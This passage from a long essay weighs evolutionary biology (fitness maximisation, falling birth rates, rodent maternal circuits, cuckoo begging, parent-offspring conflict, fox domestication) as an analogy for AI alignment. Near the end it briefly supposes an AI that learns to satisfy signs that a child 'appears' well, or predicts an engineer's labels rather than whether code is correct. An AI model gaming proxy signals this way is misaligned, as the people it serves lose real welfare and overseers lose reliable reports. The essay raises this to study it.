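The proofs assume no mutation or meiotic drive, and that all individuals face the same problem with the same options. They also assume that no animal's fitness depends on what others do, which excludes most of social life. In 2006 Grafen allowed for social behaviour by taking inclusive fitness as the quantity maximised, which counts an animal's effects on relatives in proportion to relatedness, as in Hamilton's rule.

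Relatedness can reverse the result of the Prisoner's Dilemma. If every animal met only its identical twin, cooperators would always score 3 and defectors 1, and cooperation would take over. Stuart West and Andy Gardner argued in 2013 that if animals generally act as though they are maximising something, it is inclusive fitness rather than their own number of offspring.

Grafen's 2006 proof still leaves out frequency dependence. Gardner and John Welch suggested treating the current mix of types as part of the environment that all individuals share. We can then say which behaviour is best today, but the answer may change when the mix does. In rock-paper-scissors, it would keep changing.

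Birch accepts the four links but doubts that they show where evolution leads. At the sickle-cell equilibrium the population is stable, although most individuals lack the protection that others have. If instead every individual had exactly one copy of the variant, everyone would be doing as well as possible, and by Grafen's conditions there would be nothing left to select. But a quarter of the next generation would have no copies and another quarter would have two. So having every individual do as well as possible is neither necessary nor sufficient for a population to be stable.

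The biologist Peter Hammerstein has suggested that such genetic obstacles are temporary. He compares evolution to a streetcar that makes several stops before the end of the line, and individuals do the best they can, given what the others do, only at the last stop. For example, a mutation might eventually give everyone malaria resistance without the risk of sickle-cell disease. Evolution could reach the last stop if the environment stayed the same for long enough and the right mutations arose, but no theorem can guarantee that they will. Grafen can't use this reply for his model, because he assumes that there are no mutations.

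### When it makes sense to speak of goals

Even if an animal behaves as if it were maximising inclusive fitness, it need not want to. Grafen means only that we can predict its behaviour by imagining that it wants to. *Concepts of agency in biology (Okasha, 2023)* argues that treating an organism as an agent can help scientists understand its features without settling whether it really is one. For example, we can say that a plant turns its leaves towards the sun to get more light without supposing that the plant has desires. It also notes that biologists do not usually mean such language to apply to evolution itself.

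Okasha also thinks that this way of speaking requires what he calls unity of purpose. According to a review of his book on the subject in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, an organism's parts have to contribute to a single overall goal, usually its own fitness, before we can usefully treat it as one agent. A heart and a liver meet this condition, because both help to keep the same animal alive. A gene that gets into most of an animal's sperm while reducing its number of young does not, and an organism with many such genes would be harder to describe as having one goal. Organisms meet the condition more often than groups do, because the members of a group can gain at one another's expense, as the defectors do.

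Gardner (2019) thinks Okasha pays too much attention to whether the description fits and too little to whether it leads to testable predictions. That is a fair point in favour of the ecologists, who can learn a lot by asking what an animal would do if it were trying to maximise its inclusive fitness. But a useful prediction about birds does not show that the process that produced them has a goal. Similarly, a geologist can predict where a river will flow by asking which way is easiest for the water, even though the river doesn't choose its route.

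Natural selection has none of the features that would justify saying it wants something. It cannot anticipate the future or give up a gain now for a better result later, which is why the cooperators disappear even though everybody would do better if they stayed. Soares's warning requires only that selection had a fairly steady direction over many generations, not that it wanted anything. The lack of a quantity that selection always maximises does not refute this.

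Whether selection had a steadier target depends on the trait. Birch thinks biologists should ask when selection comes close to maximising a quantity, rather than look for one it always maximises. In *Fitness Maximization*, Birch (2017) separates claims about population averages from claims about individuals, and claims about where evolution stops from claims about its direction. Combining these distinctions gives four principles, and Birch argues that none of them implies any of the others. Biologists therefore have to say which principle they mean and check whether its conditions held.

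He also suggests working backwards from traits that look close to the best possible. We can ask what kind of mating, inheritance and social life would have allowed selection to produce such a trait, then look for evidence that our ancestors lived that way. For human parental care, this would mean finding out whether much the same care helped children survive over many generations, or whether the best way to care kept changing with what other parents did.

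## Whether people still serve reproductive success

Birch's advice to say which quantity you mean also applies to arguments about birth rates. Suppose one woman has five children and four grandchildren, while her sister has two children and six grandchildren. The first did better by number of children, but the second did better by number of later descendants. If we count copies of heritable traits, we have to compare both sisters with everyone else, because a trait spreads only if its carriers out-reproduce other people. A fourth measure is the size of the species, and humanity could be doing well by that measure whichever sister did better.

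A small family is not in itself a reproductive failure, so counting births alone can mislead. Mace points out in *When not to have another baby* that an animal that reproduced at the maximum rate would not succeed in the real world. A mother who has a baby every year may be unable to feed them all.

### Copies of a trait or copies of a molecule

In MIRI's thought experiment, parents accept a treatment that replaces all their child's DNA, and MIRI takes this to show that they don't care about their genes. *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, an essay from January 2026, replies that selection never favoured copies of a molecule. "Gene" can mean a stretch of DNA, or it can mean a unit of heredity, which is whatever makes offspring take after their parents in some respect. If selection favoured copies of the molecule, animals should pack their cells with spare DNA, which would take very few resources.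 They don't, because spare DNA in a skin cell does nothing to produce another animal with the same traits.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that people may care about passing on some of their traits, but doubt that they care about genes specifically. The essay replies that passing on traits is what spreading one's genes means. Most people want many people like themselves to exist in the future, so by this measure they want roughly what selection favoured.

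The essay is right about the molecule, which considerably weakens the DNA example. If the treated children could still pass on their parents' traits, the parents would have lost nothing that selection favours. The claim about what most people want is less convincing, because selection acts on differences between individuals. Nearly everyone has two hands and can learn a language, so a childless man who is glad that future people will share these traits has done nothing to spread the heritable traits that distinguish him. Wanting children of your own who take after you is much closer to what selection favours. Many people want such children, but few want as many as they could raise.

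One commenter on the essay similarly argues that people produce babies at a rate far better than chance but far below the best possible, and thinks that whether to call this aligned is a matter of interpretation.

### Population and births today

Measured by population, humans are doing extremely well. The UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024* estimates the world's population at 8.2 billion in 2024 and projects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, followed by a slight fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. The UN projection for 2026, listed in the French demographic institute INED's table *All countries*, is 8.3 billion. Cannell's argument that evolution succeeded relies on numbers like these, and it could still hold if the population fell sharply. Half as many humans would still outnumber a typical great ape species by more than 5,000 to one.

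The number of children per woman looks much less impressive. Demographers usually measure it by the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have if current birth rates at each age held throughout her life. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) puts the world rate at 2.25, down from 3.31 in 1990. More than half of all countries are now below 2.1, roughly the level that keeps a population steady without migration. The world's population is still growing mainly because the large generations born a few decades ago are now having children.

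The UN may be overestimating future births. Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time* reports on a paper by the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, who adjusted the UN's figures for recent birth registrations. They calculate that world fertility in 2026 is at most 2.19 births per woman. They put the replacement level at 2.20 instead of the usual 2.1, because death rates and the ratio of boys to girls differ between countries. They say the gap is within the margin of error, but if current trends continue they expect the population to peak at about nine billion around 2056. The UN's own projection of the population in 2100 fell by about a billion between its 2015 and 2024 editions.

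South Korea is an extreme case. Its fertility rate was 0.8 in 2025, even after rising by 0.05 from the year before (The Korea Times, *Korea's births rise 6.7% to 254,300 in 2025*, 2026). If the rate stayed at 0.8, each generation would be about 38% the size of the one before, and 100 people would have about 15 grandchildren between them.

One argument that people have drifted away from reproductive success is that South Koreans have far more food and medicine than their ancestors but far fewer children. An optimist can reply that the average woman worldwide still has about enough children to keep the population steady, although hardly anyone is trying to maximise fitness. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* suggests that a stronger urge to reproduce might even have left fewer people alive today, because people would have had less time for the activities that led to industry and the population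 explosion that came with it. A commenter asked how anyone could define such a thing, let alone measure it, and the essay's author agreed that this was its most speculative argument.

### Whether small families pay off later

Small families might still serve reproductive success in the long run. Parents with two children can spend more on each than parents with six. If the children grow up richer and richer people have more children, the smaller family could eventually have more descendants. Several mathematical models support this idea. The anthropologist Hillard Kaplan has a different explanation. He thinks people evolved to seek wealth and status, and to balance the number of their children against these, because wealth and status once closely predicted whether children would survive and reproduce. On his account, people may still be limiting their families for the sake of these proxies,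 even though they no longer lead to more descendants now that almost all children in rich countries survive.

Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, tested both explanations on 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital in Sweden between 1915 and 1929. They used hospital and census records to find how many children each person's parents had. They then used national registers to trace the cohort's biological descendants to the end of 2009, by which time a few cohort members had great-great-grandchildren.

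To compare families at different stages, they estimated how many more children each living descendant would have, given that person's sex, age and number of children so far. They multiplied this by the descendant's relatedness to the original cohort member and added up the results. For example, a granddaughter expected to have 1.6 more children would add $0.25 \times 1.6 = 0.4$ to her grandmother's total. A 60-year-old daughter would add nothing, because she would have no more children, but her children and grandchildren would count.

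People from small families had better school marks, were more likely to go to university and earned more, and some of this advantage lasted into their grandchildren's generation. But the advantage did not give them more descendants. The cohort members had 1.7 children on average, and those who had more children had higher long-term fitness. The relationship was close to a straight line, with no sign of levelling off in the largest families. The family size that maximised fitness was therefore far above the average.

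The study also helps in choosing a measure of reproductive success. The number of children accounted for 71% of the variation in long-term fitness, so counting children works fairly well in a society like Sweden's. The number of grandchildren accounted for 94%, but the number of great-grandchildren accounted for only 53%. Many great-grandchildren had not been born by 2009, so the count favoured poorer families, who tended to have children younger. Goodman and colleagues note that if each generation is too small to replace itself, having children earlier does not help a family line in the long run and may just make it die out sooner.

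This is good evidence that Swedes who had few children were not serving their own long-term reproductive success. It is weaker evidence about what would have happened if the same couples had had more children. Parents of large families may have been healthier or had more help from relatives, and the researchers could not adjust for every such difference. The cohort also came from one part of a country with an unusually strong welfare state, although Goodman and colleagues say that two-generation studies in other rich countries have generally had similar results.

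Later studies support part of the result. Bolund and colleagues (2017) used Finnish family trees to estimate how far the same genetic influences affect people's numbers of children and grandchildren. The correlation was between 0.79 and 0.92, and it tended to be lower among poorer people and after birth rates fell. *Researchers find genetic link between number of children and grandchildren produced* (Yirka, 2014) reports a similar link in Swedish twins born in the same years as the Uppsala cohort. Neither study repeats the test over four generations, but both make it less likely that large families usually lose their advantage by the next generation.

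Soares's claim that people don't maximise fitness holds up well by this measure. Cannell can accept the Swedish result and still say the species succeeded, because he doesn't require most individuals to maximise their fitness.

### Contraception, sperm donation and the cost of children

Contraception shows what people choose when they can have sex without having children. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* lists "adaptive lag" among several evolutionary explanations for small families. On this account, selection did not shape people's minds to choose the best family size, and modern contraception has separated sex from reproduction.

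Using contraception doesn't by itself show that someone is neglecting reproductive success, because spacing births can help parents raise the children they have. Reproductive success depends on how many descendants they end up with, and the Swedish study suggests that stopping early reduced that number. But the contraceptive pill cannot be the whole explanation for small families, because the cohort already had small families and had most of its children before the pill went on sale in the 1960s. Some small families are also not a choice. *Current global status of male reproductive health* attributes falling birth rates to a mixture of personal choices and biological factors, and a couple's inability to conceive is not evidence of what they want.

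Many couples also stop using contraception because they want a baby. People who cared only about sex would have no reason to stop, so selection seems to have given humans some desire for children, or at least drives that lead to that desire.

Sperm donation is a better test of whether men want descendants as such, because the donor puts almost no money or effort into raising the child. Many countries limit how many families can use one donor, but even ten extra children would be far more than most men have. Yet, as MIRI points out, sperm banks have to pay donors. Counting traits instead of molecules doesn't help the optimist's argument here, since children conceived from a man's donations inherit his traits just as his other children do.

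Most men's lack of interest in donating sperm is weaker evidence of whether they want to be fathers. Our ancestors could not have children this way, so selection could not have favoured men who found the idea exciting. A man may badly want to raise a child but have no feelings about fathering one he will never meet.

Most parents give up far more than a donor does. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick suggest that modern societies make large families more expensive and childlessness easier, though they call this speculative. Singapore has tried to bring the cost down. IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* says that money did not help, citing a fall in fertility from 0.97 in 2024 to 0.87 in 2025 and the nearly S$7 billion the government has committed to marriage and parenthood incentives for the 2026 financial year. But money for 2026 cannot have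 affected births in 2025, and payments don't give parents more time or let them start earlier. Children remain rare in Singapore, but raising them still demands a lot of parents, so its example doesn't show that people would refuse children if raising them demanded little.

Some people also have fewer children than they want. A couple who wanted three but started too late, for example, have missed their own goal as well as having fewer children than selection favours. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* suggests that much of the gap between what people do and what selection favours may come from behaviour that serves none of their goals, such as spending hours watching short videos.

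### What a longer decline or a recovery would show

South Korea's birth rate has started to recover. Births in the first nine months of 2026 were 14.3% higher than a year earlier, the fastest rise since records began in 1981, and the fertility rate reached 0.9 in the third quarter, according to The Korea Times' *Births in Korea jump 12.2% in September, fastest nine-month growth on record* (2026). The statistics ministry attributes the rise to more marriages, more people in their thirties and improved attitudes to having children. Genes cannot have changed noticeably in two years, so the same inherited drives can evidently lead people to have more or fewer children as circumstances change.

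The recovery is still small. Xinhua's *S. Korea's births rise for 27th month in September* (2026) reports that deaths exceeded births by 4,705 that month and that marriages fell 11.7% from a year earlier. Some of the rise may also come from couples having children they had postponed, which would raise the annual rate without making their families larger in the end.

Inheritance could bring a slower recovery. Beaujouan and Solaz (2019) explain in *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* that people from large families tend to have more children themselves in societies where birth rates have already fallen. This link was negligible in most populations without deliberate birth control, and it may have appeared because people gained more control over family size. The link fits the idea that selection now favours a wish for children but doesn't establish it, because families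 pass on religion and customs as well as genes. Goodman and colleagues report that one of the most consistent findings about current selection is that it favours having a first child earlier, which people may do for many reasons besides wanting a large family.

Suppose that 90% of a population have 1.4 children per woman, the other 10% have 2.8, and all children follow their parents' example. If replacement is 2.1, the first group shrinks by a third each generation and the second grows by a third. A population of 100 million falls to 73 million, then 58, 50 and 49 million, before rising to 54 million in the fifth generation. At the low point, about 64% of people belong to the group with larger families. Real children follow their parents much less closely, so any recovery would be slower and might never come.

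The population in this example halves while selection strongly favours larger families, so a long decline would not show that selection had stopped. It would be evidence of failure by Cannell's measure, the size of the species, but only if the population fell very far. A recovery like the one in this example would not show that people had wanted descendants all along, because most of the people who didn't want many would have been replaced by the descendants of those who did. The Korean kind of recovery, in which the same people have more children once their circumstances improve, would be better evidence that people's desires still lead to reproduction. The worst result for the optimists would be a decline that continued even where children were affordable, with the children of large families choosing to have small ones.

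## How closely parental care follows a child's welfare

Birth rates show how many children people have, but not how well they look after them. In rats and birds, biologists have found that particular smells, sounds and sensations prompt particular actions by the parent. These actions usually help the young, but the link to their welfare is less direct than if the parent saw what they needed and wanted to provide it.

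A mother rat meets her pups' need for a warm nest and an empty bladder, probably without aiming at either. She builds a better nest as the birth approaches, but she may simply feel cold, since a rat that is not pregnant will build the same kind of nest if the temperature drops by a couple of degrees every few days. After the birth she licks each pup under the tail, which makes it urinate, something it often can't do unaided. She drinks the urine, which helps keep her hydrated.

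### How a rat becomes a mother

A rat that has never been pregnant usually avoids pups and sometimes kills newborn ones, but a first-time mother starts to look after hers almost as soon as they are born. Hormones explain much of the difference. *Neural circuits for mammalian parental behaviour* (Jamieson and Kohl, 2026) explains that the order of the hormones matters as well as the amount. Two of them, progesterone and oestradiol, rise during pregnancy and fall sharply at birth. If researchers remove a rat's ovaries and give her progesterone for four to ten days, a smaller dose of oestradiol is then enough to start maternal behaviour. Oxytocin, another hormone, mainly helps care to begin. Mice that lack it are slower to start, but their care is then close to normal.

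Until the late 1960s most researchers assumed that the hormones of pregnancy caused maternal behaviour. In 1967 the psychologist Jay Rosenblatt showed that rats can behave maternally without them. In experiments of this kind, a virgin female lives with foster pups, which the researchers replace once or twice a day with freshly fed ones because she has no milk. At first she avoids the pups. Over several days she becomes indifferent to them, then approaches them, and finally carries them to the nest, licks them and crouches over them as a mother would. Researchers call this process sensitisation. Rosenblatt got the same result with females that had no ovaries or pituitary gland, and even with males, which mother rats normally keep away from their young.

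The pups might still have made the females maternal by changing some other substance in their blood. Terkel and Rosenblatt (1971), in *Aspects of nonhormonal maternal behavior in the rat*, tested this by transfusing blood from virgins that had become maternal into virgins that had not. The recipients did not start retrieving pups any sooner. Females in a smaller cage did start sooner, because they had less room to avoid the pups. *Failure in the mother-young communication in domestic mammals* reports that rats without ovaries take five to seven days to become maternal, but only about two days if given oestradiol and progesterone. The hormones therefore speed up a change that contact with pups can produce by itself.

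Contact with pups does not always make virgin rats maternal. In *Activation of the tail of the ventral tegmental area*, virgin rats that had lived with pups since the pups' birth were still not maternal after eight or nine days. Virgin mice seem to learn more readily. *An accessory prefrontal cortex–thalamus circuit sculpts maternal behavior in virgin female mice* reports that virgin mice took an average of 402 seconds to bring all the pups back to the nest on the first day, 168 on the second and 73 on the third. Mothers took about 67 seconds on their first day.

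The brain circuits for parental care centre on the medial preoptic area, a small region of the hypothalamus, at the base of the brain. Female rats with damage there stop retrieving pups, grooming them and building nests, although they still move and perceive normally. Jamieson and Kohl describe a set of neurons in this region of the mouse brain that promotes care, and a set in a neighbouring region that promotes attacks on infants. Each set inhibits the other, so the circuit works like a switch. Pregnancy and motherhood push it towards care.

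Pups also become rewarding to female rats, which will press a lever to get access to them. In one type of experiment, the rats pressed more often for pups than for cocaine. Hinton similarly says that hormones reward a mother for nurturing her baby. Most of the detailed evidence comes from rodents, though brain scans often show that reward regions in human mothers respond more strongly to a mother's own baby than to a stranger's.

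Sensitisation shows that an animal can learn to care without giving birth, which fits the finding that many women grow attached to their baby gradually. But contact with pups activates circuits that natural selection had already built. According to a recent preprint that Jamieson and Kohl discuss, young mice start caring for infants abruptly between their 14th and 15th days, whatever their earlier social experience, after inputs to the preoptic area rapidly reorganise. An AI system has no caregiving circuits unless its training produces them, so Rosenblatt's rats give little reason to expect that a machine would come to care about people just by spending time with them.

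### How a warbler judges hunger

A parent that is ready to feed its young still has to judge how much food they need. It can't see how full their stomachs are, so it relies on their begging. Kilner, Noble and Davies (1999), in *Signals of need in parent-offspring communication*, studied this in reed warblers, a small bird whose chicks beg by opening their brightly coloured mouths and calling. The parents use both the sight and the sound, which together give them a more accurate idea of the chicks' need than either does alone.

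The common cuckoo exploits this rule. It hatches in the warblers' nest and throws out their eggs or chicks, so the warblers raise it alone. *How selfish is a cuckoo chick?* (Kilner and Davies, 1999) reports that a cuckoo chick grows about as fast as four reed warbler chicks combined. It therefore needs roughly a whole brood's food, but can show the warblers only one mouth. It makes up for this by calling so fast that it sounds like a nestful of warblers.

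A cuckoo chick's size alone would not get it enough food from its foster parents. Davies, Kilner and Noble (1998), in *Nestling cuckoos, Cuculus canorus, exploit hosts with begging calls*, put single blackbird or song thrush chicks as big as a cuckoo into reed warblers' nests. The warblers brought them less food than they would bring a cuckoo, until the researchers played recordings of the begging calls of a cuckoo or of a whole warbler brood beside the nest. Noble, Davies and colleagues (1999), in *The red gape of the nestling cuckoo*, reddened the mouths of some robin, dunnock and reed warbler chicks. The parents fed them no more than their other chicks, though people had supposed that no foster parent could resist the cuckoo's bright red mouth.

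In an interview with Sridhar (2017), *Revisiting Kilner et al. 1999*, Rebecca Kilner said that she and her colleagues had wanted to know whether cuckoos had a special trick, and found that "they just tap into the existing rules". The chick of a related species in Asia, Horsfield's hawk-cuckoo, imitates the missing chicks' open mouths instead of their calls, using bare patches of skin on its wings.

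The cuckoo chick is hungry and needs the food it gets. Its calls lead the warblers to feed it about as much as they would feed a brood of their own. Cowbirds also lay in other birds' nests, and Dearborn and Lichtenstein (2002) conclude that their chicks' begging can indicate how much food they need. They add that the chicks don't always manage to manipulate their hosts. *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* describes a host that reduces its care in response to exaggerated calls.

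It is harder to say how well the warblers' rule serves their own chicks. Kilner and her colleagues worked out one equation linking a chick's need to its begging and another linking begging to the parents' feeding. They hoped to combine the two to find out whether parents bring exactly the food that chicks ask for, but Kilner told Sridhar that this is still impossible because the equations are in different units.

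### When parents feed the biggest chick

Parent birds often feed larger, stronger chicks before the smallest and weakest one, which suggests that they don't always try to help the neediest. A hoopoe mother will sometimes push food into the beak of a large, silent chick while a smaller one begs beside it.

Caro, Griffin and colleagues (2016), in *Unpredictable environments lead to the evolution of parental neglect in birds*, analysed 306 studies of 143 bird species. On average, parents gave more food to chicks that begged more, but in 17 of the 61 species with suitable data they did not favour the chicks that begged most. Parents also tended to give more to larger chicks, and only 2 of 120 species favoured smaller ones.

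Much of the variation depended on food. When food was scarce for a species, parents paid less attention to begging and more to size and to features such as mouth colour, which may show how healthy a chick is. Parents also favoured large chicks more strongly in species that regularly lose part of the brood. *Food supply and provisioning behavior of parents* explains that birds that cannot predict the food supply typically lay an "optimistic" number of eggs, and the smallest chicks starve if food turns out to be scarce.

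Parents can raise more young by neglecting the one that needs them most. Suppose each of four chicks needs three worms a day to survive, but their parents can find only nine. If the parents share the worms equally, each chick gets two and a quarter, and all four die. If they ignore the smallest chick, the other three get enough to live.

The comparison across species can't prove that selection favoured this behaviour. Caro and colleagues point out that when food is short, all the chicks may be hungry and beg equally hard, so parents would learn little from the begging. But in some species, individual parents also adjust their behaviour during their lifetimes. Hihi, a New Zealand bird, pay less attention to their chicks' mouth colour when researchers give them extra food. This makes it more likely that the food supply itself changes what parents respond to.

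### Why a child asks for more than its parent will give

Parents and their young can disagree even when there is enough food to keep everyone alive. In 1974 the biologist Robert Trivers used Hamilton's reasoning to work out where they disagree. Let $b$ be the benefit to a child of some extra care, and $c$ the resulting loss to the parent's other children, including any born later. We measure both in expected offspring.

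Consider first a gene that acts in the parent. This child has a copy with probability one half, and so does each of the parent's other children. Giving the care therefore gains $\tfrac12 b$ copies and loses $\tfrac12 c$, and the gene spreads when

$$b > c.$$

Now consider a gene that acts in the child and makes it demand the care. The child certainly carries the gene, but a full brother or sister has a copy with a probability of only one half. The gene gains $b$ copies and loses $\tfrac12 c$, so it spreads when

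$$b > \tfrac12 c.$$

Parent and child both favour care when the child gains more than its siblings lose, because both parent and child then benefit. Both oppose it when the child gains less than half of what its siblings lose, because the child would then lose more through its siblings than it gained. They disagree in between. If the care reduces the siblings' expected offspring by one, the child favours taking it when its own gain is more than 0.5 expected offspring, but the parent favours giving it only when that gain is more than 1.

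Weaning is the standard example. Suppose each extra month of nursing reduces the mother's later offspring by 0.10 of a child. The benefit to the baby starts at 0.30 and falls by 0.02 a month as it learns to eat other food. After ten months the benefit has fallen to 0.10, and selection favours a mother who stops. The baby's limit is half the mother's loss, or 0.05, which the benefit doesn't reach until twelve and a half months, so their interests conflict for two and a half months. If the later children will have a different father, they will be only half-siblings of the baby. Its limit then falls to a quarter of the loss, or 0.025, and selection favours a baby that demands milk until nearly fourteen months. Selection still favours a mother who stops at ten months, because she is equally related to all her children.

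The same reasoning applies to sharing between siblings. A mother gains whenever one child gives up something that is worth more to another, but the child who gives it up gains only if a full sibling benefits by more than twice what that child loses. This may be why parents so often have to tell children to share.

The biologist Richard Alexander objected that a selfish child could not win in the long run. A gene that made the child take more than its share would later make its own children do the same, leaving it worse off as a parent. Richard Dawkins replied in *The Selfish Gene* that one could use the same argument to prove that parents can't win. The calculation above already includes the harm a greedy child does to its siblings, and the gene still spreads.

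The theory predicts that young beg harder when they are less closely related to their nestmates. Lichtenstein and Dearborn (2004) report that Briskie and colleagues found this pattern in a comparison across species. A cuckoo or cowbird chick is the extreme case because it is unrelated to any host chicks in the nest. By this reasoning, it loses nothing when they get less food, so it should take any food that benefits it. Parasitic chicks do beg more intensely than host chicks, but they may also be hungrier, and few experiments have separated the effects of hunger and relatedness.

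Trivers's result describes how far selection pulls each side, but doesn't predict which side prevails. Godfray (1995), in *Evolutionary theory of parent-offspring conflict*, reported widespread dissatisfaction that the theory had produced few testable predictions, and saw more hope in newer models of how the conflict ends. Begging can harm a chick, which can limit its demands. *Size matters but hunger prevails* lists slower growth, physical strain and a higher risk from predators. If begging is harmful enough, a well-fed chick does better to stay quiet, so parents can usually trust that a loud chick is hungry.

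In the disputed range, more care would still benefit the child, but the parent holds back. No carer with several dependants can do everything that would benefit each of them. A father of three holds back like this every day without treating any of his children badly. He could read to the youngest for another hour, but the other two need him as well.

### When parents withdraw care

Some parents treat their young much worse than by weaning them early. The anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy has studied why for most of her career. In the 1970s she watched langur monkeys in India, where males from outside sometimes take over a group and kill the unweaned infants. Hrdy's explanation was that a mother who loses her infant becomes fertile again sooner, so the new male can father young earlier. Some primatologists at first blamed overcrowding, but her explanation is now widely accepted.

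Male mice show how a rough cue can produce similar behaviour. According to *Neurobiology of Maternal Behavior in Nonhuman Mammals*, more than 90% of them kill pups they meet one to four days after mating with any female. Mouse pregnancy lasts about three weeks, so that mating can't have produced these pups. Yet 80% to 90% of the same males can later behave like parents.

Hunger and stress can also make animals neglect or attack the young. Virgin female mice may do this when researchers deprive them of food or artificially activate the neurons that drive hunger. Hunger did not make virgins aggressive if they were already used to pups. Jamieson and Kohl report that stress also affects mothers less than it affects other females. A mother mouse under threat will often run towards an exposed pup and carry it to safety. Parental care is therefore fairly reliable in an experienced parent, but it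 still depends partly on the parent's own condition.

Whether a mother rat eats her newborn pups depends partly on signals from them. She tends to eat whatever comes out during birth, including the placenta, but live pups stop her by squirming, giving off warmth and squeaking loudly. She may eat a pup that is too weak to do this, although it needs help the most.

Hrdy argues in *Mother Nature* (1999) and *Mothers and Others* (2009) that a human mother's commitment to a newborn depends heavily on whether she can expect help. Ape mothers hardly ever abandon their babies, but human mothers sometimes do, as do marmosets and tamarins, small monkeys that also rely on help to raise their young. Abandonment is most likely soon after birth, and the risk rises if the father has gone, relatives are unwilling to help or an older child is still nursing. In eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Europe, parents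 left large numbers of newborns at foundling homes, where many died.

Hrdy also describes a Paris hospital that made poor mothers stay with their babies for about the first week, after which fewer of them abandoned their babies. This resembles Rosenblatt's finding about contact, but the evidence is much weaker because nobody ran a controlled experiment and the women's circumstances may have changed in other ways.

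Hrdy argues that selection could favour maternal feelings that grow readily in some conditions and fail to grow in others. A desperate mother, like a hungry mouse, need not think about her future children, but the result for a baby born in the wrong conditions may be the same as if she had weighed it against them.

### Whether many cues make human care harder to fool

Human parents make mistakes, but they seem harder to fool than reed warblers. One explanation is that human care depends on many independent cues. A mother responds to her baby's face, smell and voice, then to its smiles, and later to the child telling her it is all right. The simplest way for her brain to connect all of these may be through a single idea, that her child is well. She would then care about the child's wellbeing rather than any one sign of it. If this is right, its proponents suggest, developers might reward an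 AI for many different signs of human wellbeing and hope that it would form the same idea.

Extra cues help a parent more when their errors are independent. Suppose a parent has five cues, each wrong 10% of the time, and goes with the majority. If the errors are independent, the majority is wrong less than 1% of the time. If a shared fault means the cues are always wrong together, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, the same as a single cue.

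In 1956 Frank Beach and Julian Jaynes found that mother rats without one of their senses still responded to their pups almost normally. Jamieson and Kohl report that disrupting two or more senses caused serious problems. Deaf or blind people also raise children well. These cases show that extra cues help when one is missing, but not what happens when one is false. For example, a parent who responded to any single cue would cope well with deafness but would be very easy to deceive.

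The warblers already combine two cues to estimate how hungry the chicks are. This makes the estimate more accurate when the chicks are their own, but it also lets a cuckoo chick make up for one weak cue by exaggerating the other. Extra cues protect a parent from deception only if a strong signal of one kind cannot make up for the absence of another.

A better test would use conflicting cues. Researchers could play parents a recording of their baby crying while a camera shows it asleep, and see which cue they believe and whether they go to check. They could also train some artificial agents on one sign of a simulated child's wellbeing and others on ten, keeping the total reward the same, then fake one sign at a time. If the proposal is right, the agents trained on ten signs should neglect the child less often. The support for it would be much stronger if those agents also looked after the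 child when every familiar sign was false and only some new kind of evidence showed that the child was in trouble.

Without that last result, an agent might have formed the idea that the child *appears* well, which fits the ten signs as closely as the idea that it *is* well. An AI that learns to predict an engineer's labels instead of whether code is correct makes the same kind of mistake. Even people with similar bodies and lives disagree about what love requires, so a machine with a very different life might also connect the ten signs through an idea that no parent would recognise.

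Human parents also know how the world works. A nursing mother's milk may start to flow by reflex when a baby cries in a film, but she knows there is no baby in the room. This knowledge may protect her from deception more than the number of cues does. Nobody has yet distinguished between these explanations.

### The child who does not want the needle

A four-year-old girl at the doctor's screams that she doesn't want a vaccination, and her father holds her still while she gets it. He overrides her wishes for the sake of her welfare, and most people think he is right.

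If a father taking his daughter to be vaccinated cared only about seeing her smile in the next minute, he would take her home. If he cared about how often she will smile over her whole life, he would probably have her vaccinated, because a serious disease would prevent far more smiles than a sore arm. The longer view makes this crude cue a much better guide to her welfare. But it could also justify overruling her about almost anything, such as which friends she makes or what she studies, as long as he was confident that she would smile more overall.

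One way to limit when a parent may overrule his daughter is to ask whether she would later agree. Most adults are glad that their parents had them vaccinated. But a parent could cheat by bringing a child up to approve of whatever he had done. So he should consider two future versions of his daughter, one vaccinated and one not, and overrule her only if he is very confident that both would think it right to insist. Vaccination fits this test well. The test would rarely allow him to choose her career, because a daughter who had been left to choose for herself would seldom wish that he had forced her.

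The test of later agreement works only if the child will grow up and the parent can roughly predict what she will think. A carer cannot rely on it in the same way if the dependant's judgement will never improve. It is easier to predict that someone will be glad not to have had measles than what she will think about a way of life that nobody has tried.

Vaccination serves the girl's welfare and her father's reproductive success equally well, so we can't tell from his decision which one guides him. The adopted child and MIRI's injured two-year-old are cases where human care can follow the child's welfare without serving the parent's fitness. A reed warbler that feeds a cuckoo also gives care that doesn't serve its own fitness, but only because the cuckoo gives the signals that prompt feeding.

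In most of the animals here, parents respond directly to cues. Selection favoured responses that increased the parents' own reproduction, which is why parents sometimes ignore a child in need. Responding to cues benefits the child as long as the cues reflect its welfare and helping that child would usually have increased the parents' reproduction. People can go further because they can think about what is good for a child and notice when a cue is misleading, but they still have to care enough to act on what they know. Many of the mothers in Hrdy's cases must have known that their baby needed them, and some gave the baby up because they had nobody to help them keep it.

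## What breeding and keeping animals has produced

People have chosen which foxes, dogs and chickens breed, usually picking the ones that suited them, whereas nobody chose the cues that make a reed warbler feed a chick. Many owners also feed their animals, pay their vet bills and worry about them. Alignment can therefore run in both directions, with animals serving their owners' aims and owners serving their animals' welfare.

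### Foxes bred for friendliness

In 1959 the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes in Novosibirsk, Siberia. Domestic animals of many species have floppy ears, white patches or curly tails, and he suspected that these features are side effects of selecting for tameness. In *Early Canid Domestication*, his colleague Trut (1999) describes the experiment, which was still running 14 years after Belyaev's death.

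The experimenters started with 30 male and 100 female foxes, most of them from a fur farm in Estonia. Once a month, starting when a pup was one month old, an experimenter offered it food by hand and tried to stroke it. The team graded each fox at seven or eight months. Foxes in the lowest class fled from people or bit them, those in the middle class tolerated handling, and those in the top class wagged their tails and whined. By the sixth generation, some foxes whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters, so the team added a higher class, the "domesticated elite".

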